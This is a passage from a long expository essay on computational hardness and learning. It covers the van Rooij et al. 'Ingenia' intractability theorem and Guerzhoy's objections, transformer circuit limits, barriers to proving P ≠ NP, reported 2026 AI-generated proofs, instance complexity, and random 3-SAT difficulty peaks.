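Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of weights. One reason is that the theorem is about fitting this particular small network, and a larger one can be easier to train. A network with a separate reading node for each "yes" example, set to respond to that example alone, can fit any table that doesn't contradict itself. Blum and Rivest themselves described two networks of which the more powerful can be trained in polynomial time, although training the weaker one is NP-complete. Another reason is that engineers don't need a perfect fit.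 The usual training method repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and they stop when the error is small enough.

### Ciphers that no learner can imitate

A network that has only memorised its examples may fail on new ones. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of learning in which the learner receives random examples labelled by a hidden rule and must, with high probability, produce a program that labels nearly all new examples correctly.

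Michael Kearns and Valiant proved in 1989 that some simple classes of rules cannot be learned efficiently in this sense if standard cryptography is secure. One such class is finite automata, machines that read their input one symbol at a time and whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states they are in.

The proof turns a cipher into a learning problem. In public-key cryptography anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. A spy can therefore encrypt a million random messages and label each encrypted version with the last bit of the original. The rule that produces the labels is short and quick to apply for anyone with the key. If an efficient method could learn this rule well enough to predict the last bit of new messages better than chance, the spy could discover something about every message sent with that key. If the cipher is secure, no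 such method exists. A larger network doesn't help this time, because the result applies whatever kind of program the learner produces.

Kearns and Valiant had to assume more than P ≠ NP, and there is evidence that this is hard to avoid. In *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao consider learners that may output any efficient program. They show that no reduction in a large class can be used to prove such learning hard assuming only P ≠ NP, unless a hierarchy of complexity classes built on top of NP collapses, which theorists do not expect.

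According to *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that some classes of rules are hard to learn even when every input is equally likely. These rules are unusual, though, because they come from ciphers, which cryptographers design so that nobody can work them out from examples.

### Inductive bias

Whether a learner succeeds on new cases depends on which rules it prefers. Suppose a rule depends on three yes-or-no questions, and a learner has seen the right answer in six of the eight possible cases. Four rules agree with everything it has seen, one for each way of answering the two remaining cases. Averaged over those four rules, any guess about an unseen case is right half the time. The "no free lunch" theorems generalise this example by showing that, averaged over all possible rules, no learner does better on unseen cases than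 any other.

A learner beats chance only if it has an inductive bias, a preference for some rules over others that fit the data equally well, and if the rules it prefers tend to be the true ones. A convolutional network, a design widely used for images, applies the same small filter across the whole picture. A layer that connects each of 10,000 pixels to each of 10,000 nodes has 100 million weights, whereas a three-by-three-pixel filter has nine. Nine weights can express only a few of the possible rules about 10,000 pixels, but these include rules that treat an edge the same way wherever it appears, and photographs follow many such rules.

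Inductive bias explains how a learner can succeed on the data it is given while a worst-case theorem remains true. Any bias that helps with photographs still fails on a secure cipher. Anyone who applies such a theorem to a real task therefore has to show that the task contains the hard rules.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

The most ambitious recent claim of this kind is that nobody can feasibly build a human-like mind by learning from data. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, present it as a mathematical proof. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as they like and wants to turn them into a program that behaves like a person. The formal version, AI-by-Learning, has these parts:

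- *D* is the distribution that the examples come from. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* zeros and ones, with a behaviour *b*.
- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them suit each situation, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time.
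- *K* is the greatest length the program may have, which represents the memory Ingenia can use.
- *ε*(*n*) and *δ*(*n*) are margins that may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* for some fixed *d*. Van Rooij and colleagues call such margins non-negligible.

Given *K* and a way of sampling from *D*, Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than *K*, that with probability at least *δ*(*n*) satisfies

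Pr<sub>*s*∼*D<sub>n</sub>*</sub>[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The left side is how often the program does something a person might do, and the fraction on the right is how often random guessing would. This requirement is extremely weak. If *n* is 10,000 and both margins are 1/*n*, a program in the example above needs to be right 1.01% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing, and only one attempt in 10,000 has to produce such a program.

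The other conditions also make Ingenia's task easier. The data contain no errors, Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. The result also holds if every candidate program runs quickly, so it is compatible with van Rooij's earlier thesis that human cognition is tractable. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that real engineers, who train on text scraped from the internet, face a harder problem than Ingenia, so a proof that Ingenia's problem is intractable applies to them too.

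### The Ingenia theorem step by step

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, whose intractability follows from a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara. The solver can draw random examples, each a string of *n* bits with a one-bit label, and has a size limit *k*. One of two things is guaranteed to be true:

- *Perfect*: some efficient program of size at most *k* predicts the label correctly every time.
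- *Chance*: no program of size at most *k*, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2<sup>*n*<sup>1−*c*</sup></sup>, where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

The solver must decide which of the two cases holds. With *n* = 10,000 and *c* = 1/2, the extra term is about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup>, so no program of the permitted size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The two cases are very different, but telling them apart is hard for the same reason that a good cipher is hard to distinguish from random letters.

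The Ingenia theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues prove it by contradiction:

1. Assume that a fast learning method, M, solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the human behaviour in that situation. There are two possible behaviours, so chance is 1/2. Set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run M on samples from the instance many times, since each run only has to succeed with probability *δ*(*n*). If that probability is 1/100, the chance that 1,000 runs all fail is about one in 23,000.
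4. Test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the most accurate one. Distinguishing 50.01% from 50% takes a few hundred million samples, but the number grows only polynomially as the margin shrinks.
5. Answer "perfect" if the best program is non-negligibly better than chance, and "chance" if it is not.

In the perfect case a suitable program exists, so M very probably finds one that passes the test. In the chance case no program of the permitted size can pass. The procedure is therefore fast and almost always right, which contradicts the intractability of Perfect-vs-Chance, so M cannot exist.

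Step 5 needs the limit on program size. In the chance case, a program longer than *k* might beat a coin toss, and if M could return it, the procedure would give the wrong answer. Like Blum and Rivest's theorem, this one requires the learner to find a small solution. The limit also explains how the proof can start from an NP-hard problem, since the barrier that Applebaum and colleagues found applies to learners without a size limit. But buying more memory would not help Ingenia. If standard cryptography is secure, learners fail on Kearns and Valiant's ciphers even when they may produce any efficient program, so a version of the theorem without the size limit would also be true.

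Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be like a human mind, or even "a coherent capacity that is part of that mind". They call existing systems decoys, and predict that rigorous tests will reveal large differences from people even if the systems seem human-like. In their view, the theorem also covers single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each must handle an unlimited range of situations.

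They add that building a mind piece by piece cannot work either. If engineers could feasibly learn each capacity and join the results, they could feasibly build the whole. This argument shows at most that learning the pieces and joining them cannot both be feasible. Vision, for example, might be easy to learn but hard to combine with everything else. The claim about single capacities therefore depends on whether the theorem applies to each one directly.

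### Guerzhoy's objection

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) places the error in step 2 above, where the proof relabels strings as situations. *D* starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but after the relabelling it is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance instance supplies. A method that learns how people behave might fail completely on strings from that distribution, so its existence would not make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable.

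The appendix to the original paper avoids this gap by requiring M to succeed "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can then work, but points out that AI-by-Learning has become the problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples, which has been known to be impossible in general since Valiant's work. The proof shows that each learning method fails on some distribution, but the claim about AI requires every method to fail on one particular distribution, human behaviour. Guerzhoy compares this with calling a particular logic formula intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete, when the formula might have only two-part conditions and so be easy to solve.

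He also shows that the same argument would prove it intractable to learn to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. Yet a convolutional network learned to do this well in 2012. Every step of the proof stays the same if "photograph" replaces "situation" and "label" replaces "behaviour", because the proof uses no fact about *D* except that a program can sample from it quickly.

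Another of Guerzhoy's examples is learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. This is easy to learn for images of any size, yet the proof would imply that it is intractable. A defender could reply to the ImageNet example that ImageNet is a narrow task with images of limited size, whereas intractability concerns what happens as situations grow, but that reply doesn't answer the brightness example.

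The low bar in the theorem makes the problem worse. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, no efficient learner could beat chance by a non-negligible margin as situations grew longer. A program that guesses the next word at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 is right once in 50,000 attempts on average. One that is right once in a hundred beats chance by a factor of 500. No result at a fixed length can refute a claim about growth, but if a program maintained that accuracy as texts got longer, this would be strong evidence that human language is not one of the hard distributions.

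### The defence, and three obstacles to a repair

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that cognition is a form of computation, so some computational process must generate human behaviour, but they leave the distribution open because they do not claim to know which process it is. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it significant that the theorem covers only distributions that a program can sample quickly, a condition that human behaviour presumably meets. Guerzhoy replies that this condition excludes very little. A program can quickly produce gibberish that no person would write, or the outputs of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. Human behaviour has much structure that these distributions lack. If the data are chess moves, for example, they have to follow the rules of chess.

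Guerzhoy claims only that the theorem leaves open whether human-like AI can be learned. He thinks there are three obstacles to repairing the proof.

The first is that a reduction needs a mathematical definition of "human-like", and nobody has one. Without one, no one can prove that the strings in a hard instance are possible human behaviour.

Someone might instead look for a hard subset of human behaviour. People can follow algorithms, including encryption algorithms, with pen and paper, and van Rooij and colleagues themselves consider it reasonable to assume that people aided in this way can in principle compute any computable function. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms in practice. Learning is also much easier when the data include every line of someone's long multiplication than when they include only the question and the answer. Nobody could predict messages that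 a person has encrypted with a secret random pad, but we would learn nothing interesting about human intelligence from that failure, so whoever chooses a subset has to explain why learning it matters.

The remaining obstacle is inductive bias. A learner's preferences might suit human behaviour as well as convolutional filters suit photographs, in which case the failure of blind search would be irrelevant. According to a 2024 report on the Dutch-language site Neerlandistiek of a talk by van Rooij, learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a design. The theorem still covers every learner, whatever its bias, as long as the distribution can be anything. If the distribution is restricted to human behaviour, a proof has to show that even the learner with the most suitable bias fails,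 and nobody knows what that learner would be.

### The dispute in 2026

In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest cite their theorem as having shown that training systems up to human-level cognition is intractable, and write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI this way. They don't address the objection about the distribution. Their preprint claims that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour reliably. The version that *Current Directions in Psychological Science* published in June 2026 replaces "possibly" with "realistically" and limits the claim to domain-general behaviour.

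In a footnote to the preprint, Van Rooij and Guest also concede that AI systems may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks". This fits the evidence better, but it weakens the theorem as evidence about particular problems. They give no formal test for whether a task is well-circumscribed, and the proof does not make the distinction. Translating news articles or recognising animals in photographs might count as well-circumscribed, and then the theorem would give no reason to expect either to be hard.

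Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, repeats his diagnosis and adds an argument from evolution, a physical process that produced organisms that use language. If producing them were computationally intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He concludes that in this debate, assuming P ≠ NP may amount to assuming the answer.

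This argument is weaker than his reply to the proof. Ingenia has to learn from samples of human behaviour, whereas evolution had none and worked by testing organisms in their environment. These tasks could differ greatly in difficulty. Evolution also had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, so its success doesn't show that the task is feasible for a laboratory. But it does count against the broader claim that no feasible physical process could produce a human-like mind.

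### What a proof for one learned capacity would need

A sound proof that learning is hard must cover a family of distributions of growing size. If it covered only one fixed distribution, even an exact record of how people talk, some program would imitate that distribution, and a "learning method" that printed this program without looking at any data would be extremely fast. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but in complexity theory its existence is enough to defeat the proof. The family in the Ingenia theorem includes every distribution that a program can sample quickly, which is far too broad for a claim about people.

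Learning how words change their form is a more promising subject. The family could contain every system of word forms that a human language might have, and size could be measured by the number of interacting rules. Linguists often model such rules with finite automata, and Kearns and Valiant proved that automata are hard to learn in general. But the automata in their proof decode ciphers, and someone would have to show that the rules of possible human languages can do this too. Koskenniemi and Church's observation that languages seldom have more than two harmony processes suggests that this would be difficult.

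The proof would also need a sensible standard of success. The claim that no learner can do better than chance is very strong, but a learner that does moderately well across the family would refute it. It would be more realistic to prove that no efficient learner can reach a native speaker's accuracy, which would be consistent with the partial success of many systems.

The greatest difficulty is that children learn whichever language surrounds them within a few years. If the family contains only languages that children can learn, then children are already an example of a learner that succeeds on all of it. Assuming that brains have no exponential advantage over computers, a hardness proof for this family has to assume that the machine lacks something children have, such as their inborn biases, the chance to speak and be corrected, or the sight of what words refer to. A proof that nobody can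 feasibly learn a language from text alone would be an important result about text as a source of data, but it would not show that language itself is too complex for machines to learn.

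## Why most hardness proofs are conditional and say little about a single instance

Nearly every hardness proof described so far depends on an unproved assumption. The reduction from 3-SAT to Bayesian networks shows that inference is at least as hard as 3-SAT, but not that 3-SAT is hard. If someone found a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, the reduction would still be correct, but it would no longer be a reason to think that inference is slow.

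The main evidence that P and NP differ is that people have long tried and failed to find fast methods for certain problems. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to the general version of this one, so a fast method for any of them would give fast methods for all the others. People in many fields have looked for a fast method for their own problem, and nobody has found one.

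The assumptions differ in strength:

| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Exact inference, Visual Match, word analysis under arbitrary rules and training a three-node network are hard | P ≠ NP |
| Deciding whether a plan exists is hard | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Exact inference is efficient only if treewidth is small | Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| Some simple classes of rules are hard to learn | Standard cryptography is secure |
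| Chess on an *n* × *n* board and planning for several agents with separate observations are hard | Nothing |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis may already have been disproved. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis, and the scientists who proposed it are among the experts OpenAI asked to examine the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, treats the hypothesis as refuted and says the news lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%.

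The drop is small because the hypothesis is much stronger than P ≠ NP. A method that solved 3-SAT in 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps would refute the hypothesis, but its running time would still grow faster than any polynomial. Inference in tangled networks would not become faster, because the proof of the treewidth theorem translates 3-SAT into inference and not the other way round, but there would no longer be a proof that this inference has to be slow.

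### Hardness without assumptions

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, states that programs with enough extra time can solve problems that faster programs cannot. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a program *n* characters long answers "no" within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps when given its own text as input. A machine can decide this in exponential time by running the program for that many steps.

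Suppose that a polynomial-time program, Q, always answered this question correctly, and give Q its own text.

- If Q answers "no", it has just answered "no" in time, so the right answer was "yes".
- If Q answers "yes", it has not answered "no", so the right answer was "no".

Q is wrong either way, so no such program exists. (If Q is so short that it cannot finish in 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, adding blank lines increases *n* until it can.) Diagonalisation is the technique of constructing a problem that defeats every fast program in turn.

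The question about programs is in EXP, so EXP contains a problem outside P. Every problem in EXP reduces to an EXP-complete problem such as chess on an *n* × *n* board. A fast method for this kind of chess would therefore let us build Q, which cannot exist.

The argument doesn't extend to NP, because there is no known quick way to check an answer to the question about programs. P lies inside NP, NP inside PSPACE, and PSPACE inside EXP. Since P and EXP differ, at least one of these classes is larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which.

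### The best known circuit bound

Another way to prove that P and NP differ would be to show that some problem in NP needs very large circuits. A circuit takes *n* true-or-false inputs and combines them through gates, each of which computes a function of two values. Every polynomial-time program has an equivalent series of circuits, one for each input length, whose number of gates grows only polynomially. If a problem in NP needed more gates than that, no polynomial-time program could solve it, so P and NP would differ.

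Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost every function of *n* inputs needs about 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*n* gates, because there are far too few smaller circuits to compute them all. For 100 inputs that is more than 10<sup>28</sup> gates. But his argument doesn't identify any particular function that needs so many. For an explicit function, one that we can specify and compute efficiently, the best proven lower bound is about 3.1*n*, or roughly 310 gates for 100 inputs. Li and Yang (2021) proved this bound in *3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions*, and they note that nobody can rule out that every problem in NP has circuits of 10*n* gates.

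Li and Yang's method, gate elimination, is easiest to follow with parity, which is true when an odd number of inputs are true. Fixing one input makes at least one gate unnecessary. The answer remains undetermined until the last input is fixed, so we can repeat this step *n* − 1 times, and the circuit must have had at least *n* − 1 gates. Li and Yang use a function whose answer remains undetermined under a much wider range of restrictions, and a long case analysis shows that each step removes more gates.

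Norbert Blum reached a lower bound of 3*n* in 1984, and no one improved on it for more than thirty years. Each step of the method removes only a few gates, so the method seems unable to give a bound better than a constant times *n*. The problem description *Prove a (3.1+eps)n circuit lower bound over the full binary basis* reports that a search for a better bound in August 2026 found none.

### Three barriers to a proof

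Part of the reason for such slow progress is that theorists have proved that whole families of techniques cannot settle P versus NP.

Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 that ordinary diagonalisation is not enough. They imagined computers with an oracle, a box that answers questions of one kind in a single step. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem still works if every computer has the same box, because a machine with the box can run any program that uses it. Proofs with this property are said to relativise. Baker, Gill and Solovay then described two boxes:

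- One answers any question in PSPACE. With this box, finding a solution is as fast as checking one, so P equals NP.
- The other holds passwords. For each length there is either one secret password or none, and the box reveals only whether a guess is right. Checking a password takes one question, but finding out whether a 100-bit password exists may take 2<sup>100</sup> guesses, so P and NP differ.

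A relativising proof that P ≠ NP would also apply to computers with the PSPACE box, where P = NP. The password box rules out a relativising proof that P = NP in the same way.

The natural proofs barrier, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich published in 1997, applies to proofs of lower bounds on circuit size. Many such proofs identify a property that most functions have, that no function with a small circuit has, and that a fast test can detect from a table of the function's outputs. Showing that an NP problem has the property would prove that it needs large circuits.

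But the same test would break strong ciphers. Cryptographers believe that pseudorandom functions exist. A small circuit can compute such a function with a secret key, but nobody can feasibly distinguish its outputs from random ones. The test would distinguish them, since a random function usually has the property and a pseudorandom function never does. So if strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, there is no natural proof that P ≠ NP. Fan, Li and Yang (2021) showed in *The Exact Complexity of Pseudorandom Functions* that if pseudorandom functions exist at all, about 2*n* gates are enough to compute one.

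Around 1990, theorists found techniques that avoid the relativisation barrier by turning logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. The resulting polynomial can also be evaluated at numbers such as 5, which are not truth values. Two different polynomials have different values at most points, so a few random checks can expose a false claim about a formula.

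In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that these techniques have a similar limit, which they named algebrisation. They gave computers an oracle and a polynomial version of it that is also defined at the extra numbers. The arithmetic proofs still work in this setting, but whether P equals NP depends on the oracle. A proof that P ≠ NP must therefore use some fact about computation that these techniques do not use.

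### The proofs of November 2026

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof that the classes VP and VNP differ. Leslie Valiant had proposed this in 1979 as an arithmetic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The standard example compares the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, there is a fast way to compute the determinant, but nobody has found one for the permanent.

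As Aaronson describes it, Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* grid by additions and multiplications takes at least exp(*c*(log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup>) operations for some constant *c*. This bound grows faster than any polynomial, but far more slowly than the roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> operations that the best known method uses. Both proofs end with a diagonalisation, and Aaronson thinks this is how they avoid the natural proofs barrier.

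A day later OpenAI released a proof that the number of operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows like *n*<sup>2.25</sup>, and that no method can make it grow more slowly. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was most surprised by this lower bound, because he had never expected such a bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

These are bounds on arithmetic operations, so they don't improve the 3.1*n* bound for true-or-false circuits. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* points out that VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP. Three independent proof-checking programs accepted Anthropic's proof, but at the time there was no public record of a full review by human mathematicians.

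Experts disagree about how soon P versus NP will be resolved. Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP to 96% and now feels a proof is "not far", while a December post on the blog Computational Complexity cautioned against expecting AI to settle the question soon. A proof that P ≠ NP would make the hardness results for vision, language and inference unconditional, but they would still be about the worst case.

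### What a transformer can do in one pass

Limits are easier to prove for one type of machine than for all machines. The transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the words of a text at once. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that one pass through such a network can solve only problems in the class TC<sup>0</sup>.

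TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with polynomially many gates. Depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. Each gate takes any number of true-or-false inputs and outputs whether the number of true ones reaches some threshold. The theorem assumes log precision, meaning that each number inside the network has about log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) binary digits for a text of *n* words, or about 20 for a million words. *Transformers in Uniform TC<sup>0</sup>* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision.

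Suppose a text lists 1,000 shuffles of five cups in a row, and the problem is to find where each cup ends up. A circuit can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds. A million shuffles take twenty. Because the number of rounds grows only logarithmically, the problem is in the class NC<sup>1</sup>. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that it is among the hardest problems in that class.

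A network with a fixed number of layers has too few rounds to process a long enough list of shuffles, unless there is a shortcut. A shortcut exists for four cups, because shuffles of four objects break down into simpler parts that threshold gates can handle by counting. Nobody knows a shortcut for five. If one existed, TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> would be equal, which theorists doubt but cannot rule out, so this limit is also conditional.

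The limit for planning can be proved without such an assumption. Bylander's general planning problem is PSPACE-complete, and mathematicians have proved that PSPACE contains problems outside the version of TC<sup>0</sup> in Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem. So no transformer can solve all planning problems exactly in a single pass. As Merrill and Sabharwal note, their limits apply only to long enough inputs, so a transformer may do well on short ones.

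Their theorem also doesn't cover a network that reads its own earlier output, as language models do when they write out their reasoning. Such a model can write down the new order of the cups after each shuffle, so the next pass only has to apply one shuffle to an order it can read. Tracking 1,000 shuffles then takes 1,000 easy passes. More generally, a transformer allowed polynomially many intermediate steps can in principle carry out any polynomial-time computation.

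The cups and the shuffles are the same with or without written steps, so the theorem is evidence about the combination of shuffle-tracking and a transformer that has to answer at once. A model losing track of the cups doesn't show that tracking them is complex, since a child with a pencil can do it. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any network as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Engineers value that parallelism because it makes huge-scale training practical, so they may accept the limits and rely on written steps.

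### One question at a time

Every theorem so far concerns an infinite family of questions, but many real problems are single questions, such as whether White can force a win from the opening position in chess. A program that prints "yes" and a program that prints "no" both finish immediately, and one of them is right. A fast, correct program therefore exists for this question, even though nobody knows which of the two it is.

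The same is true of any finite set of questions, because a table can store all the answers. A table of every position in ordinary chess would be far too large to build, but its size is fixed, so growth rates don't apply to it. The theorem about *n* × *n* boards therefore has no consequences for the 8 × 8 board, and the similar theorem about Go has none for the 19 × 19 board. Likewise, P ≠ NP could be true even if every 3-SAT formula with fewer than a trillion variables were easy to solve.

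Asking which family of problems a single question belongs to doesn't tell us how hard it is, because it belongs to many. Suppose someone at Meta wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. If the size of the group is part of the input, finding such a group is an NP-complete problem. If the size is always 300 and only the number of users, *n*, can grow, trying every group takes about *n*<sup>300</sup> steps, which is polynomial, so the problem is in P. The same search is an instance of both problems. Brute force is equally hopeless under either description, because three billion users form more than 10<sup>2,200</sup> groups of 300.

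A single instance of an NP-complete problem can also turn out to be solvable. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, it took until May 2004 to prove that no shorter tour exists, and the whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. Anyone can now look up the answer.

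### Instance complexity

Some questions nevertheless seem harder than others, and *Instance Complexity* (Ko, Orponen and colleagues, 1991; *Journal of the ACM*, 1994) tries to define what that means for one instance. It deals with the problem of stored answers by counting the program's length as well as its running time.

Let *A* be a yes-or-no problem, *x* one of its instances and *t* a time limit that may grow with the length of the input. The instance complexity of *x*, written ic<sup>*t*</sup>(*x* : *A*), is the length of the shortest program that meets three conditions:

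- It finishes within the time limit on every input.
- It never gives a wrong answer to any instance of *A*, although it may answer "don't know".
- It answers *x* correctly.

Without the ban on wrong answers, a program that always printed "yes" would make every instance with the answer "yes" look easy.

A program can always meet the conditions by storing *x* and its answer and replying "don't know" to everything else. Such a program is about as long as the shortest description from which a computer can quickly reproduce *x*. Suppose a 3-SAT formula has no such description shorter than 10,000 bits. If a 500-bit program can settle the formula by recognising some pattern in it, and never gives a wrong answer on other formulas, the instance is fairly easy. If no program much shorter than 10,000 bits can settle it, Ko and colleagues consider it intrinsically hard, since no method does much better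 than storing the formula and its answer.

The definition is consistent with the standard theory. Ko and colleagues proved that a problem is in P exactly when, for some polynomial time limit, a single constant bounds the instance complexity of every instance. If the problem is in P, one fast program handles every instance. Conversely, if such a constant exists, only finitely many programs are no longer than it, so a single program can run all the reliable ones and return any answer other than "don't know".

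Ko and colleagues also proved that every problem that is hard for exponential time, such as chess on an *n* × *n* board, has infinitely many intrinsically hard instances. For NP-hard problems, they needed an unproved assumption, an exponential-time analogue of P ≠ NP.

They conjectured that every problem without a fast method has infinitely many such instances. *Random Strings Make Hard Instances* (Buhrman and Orponen, 1996) proves this for problems complete for exponential time. *Hard Instances of Hard Problems* (Lutz, Mhetre and Srinivasan) shows that almost every instance of almost every problem in exponential time is about as hard as possible. But *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets* (Kummer, 1994) refutes a version of the conjecture with no time limit.

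None of these theorems can be used to prove that a particular instance is hard. Instance complexity depends on the programming language, and changing the language can change it by a constant. That makes no difference to a theorem about infinitely many instances, but for a single instance the constant can be as large as the complexity itself. For example, a language could have a one-letter command that recognises the map of Sweden and prints the length of the shortest tour.

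It is also much harder to show that an instance is hard than that it is easy, because one short program is enough to show that it is easy, while showing that it is hard requires ruling out every shorter program. Kolmogorov complexity has the same difficulty, and Gregory Chaitin proved a general limit on what anyone can prove about it. Ko and colleagues thought instance complexity was probably uncomputable but had no proof.

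A short question also can't have high instance complexity, because storing it with its answer takes little more space than the question itself. The opening position in chess fits on one line, so it is easy by this measure, although nobody has worked out whether White can force a win. Instance complexity measures the length of the program that gives the answer, not the work of finding that program. In the Swedish case, the 85 years of processing went into that work. Even that figure depends on the methods the researchers used, and a better method might have needed far less.

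## Typical instances: measured running times and sudden changes in difficulty

A worst-case proof gives no running time for an ordinary instance. Leonid Levin introduced a definition of hardness for typical instances in 1986, but few natural problems are known to be hardest in his sense. Cook and Mitchell (1997) report in *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem* that 3-SAT with a natural choice of random formulas is not one of them. For most practical problems, researchers can therefore only measure difficulty, by generating many instances, running a solver on them and recording how long it takes.

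### Random 3-SAT

A program makes a random 3-SAT formula by picking three different variables for each condition and putting "not" in front of each variable with probability one half. The experimenter chooses the number of variables and the number of conditions per variable.

Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, varied this ratio and ran a standard solver on the resulting formulas. The solver sets one variable, works out which other values that choice forces, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. With 50 variables, it solved most formulas very quickly at ratios below 3. Formulas with ratios above 6 were only moderately harder, but those in between took far more work. In the same range, the share of formulas with a solution fell from nearly all to nearly none. The solver did the most work close to the ratio at which half the formulas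 had a solution.

Crawford and Auton (1996), in *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, put that ratio at about 4.27 for 200 variables. They measured effort in branch points, the moments at which the solver has to try a variable both ways. These are their averages:

| Variables | Branch points, ratio about 4.27 | Branch points, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 3 |
| 200 | 1,268 | 8 |
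| 300 | 44,646 | 24 |

The effort doubled with every 19.5 extra variables near the peak and with every 68 at ratio 10. For problems with 1,000 variables, the solver needed about 26,000 branch points at ratio 10. It would need about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> near the peak if the trend there continued to that size.

The average number of solutions explains much of this. Each condition rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so a given assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. A formula with *n* variables and *m* conditions therefore has 2<sup>*n*</sup> × (7/8)<sup>*m*</sup> solutions on average. For 200 variables, that is about 10<sup>37</sup> at ratio 2, so a solver can make many poor choices and still find a solution. At ratio 10 the average is about 10<sup>−56</sup>, so there is almost certainly no solution. The solver can show this quickly because contradictions appear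 after a few choices.

Near the peak, many assignments satisfy almost every condition. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), found the same pattern in graph colouring, where neighbouring points must get different colours. Their solver often coloured nearly all the points before it failed, then had to undo most of the colouring. These near-solutions differed greatly from one another, so repairing one seldom led to a real solution.

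The peak in difficulty is an average over formulas that have a solution and formulas that don't. According to *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT* (2026), as the ratio of clauses to variables rises, formulas with a solution become harder and rarer, while those without one become easier and more common. Average difficulty is highest where these trends cross.

### How much depends on the solver and the source of instances

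Cheeseman and his colleagues conjectured that every NP-complete problem has a critical value of this kind, and that problems in P either have none or have one only at a fixed, small size. They thought another example was the Hamiltonian circuit problem, the problem of deciding whether a route along the links of a network can visit every point once and return to the start. Their solver had difficulty with networks at the density where such routes first become likely. They acknowledged that better search methods might exist, but did not expect them to change the pattern.

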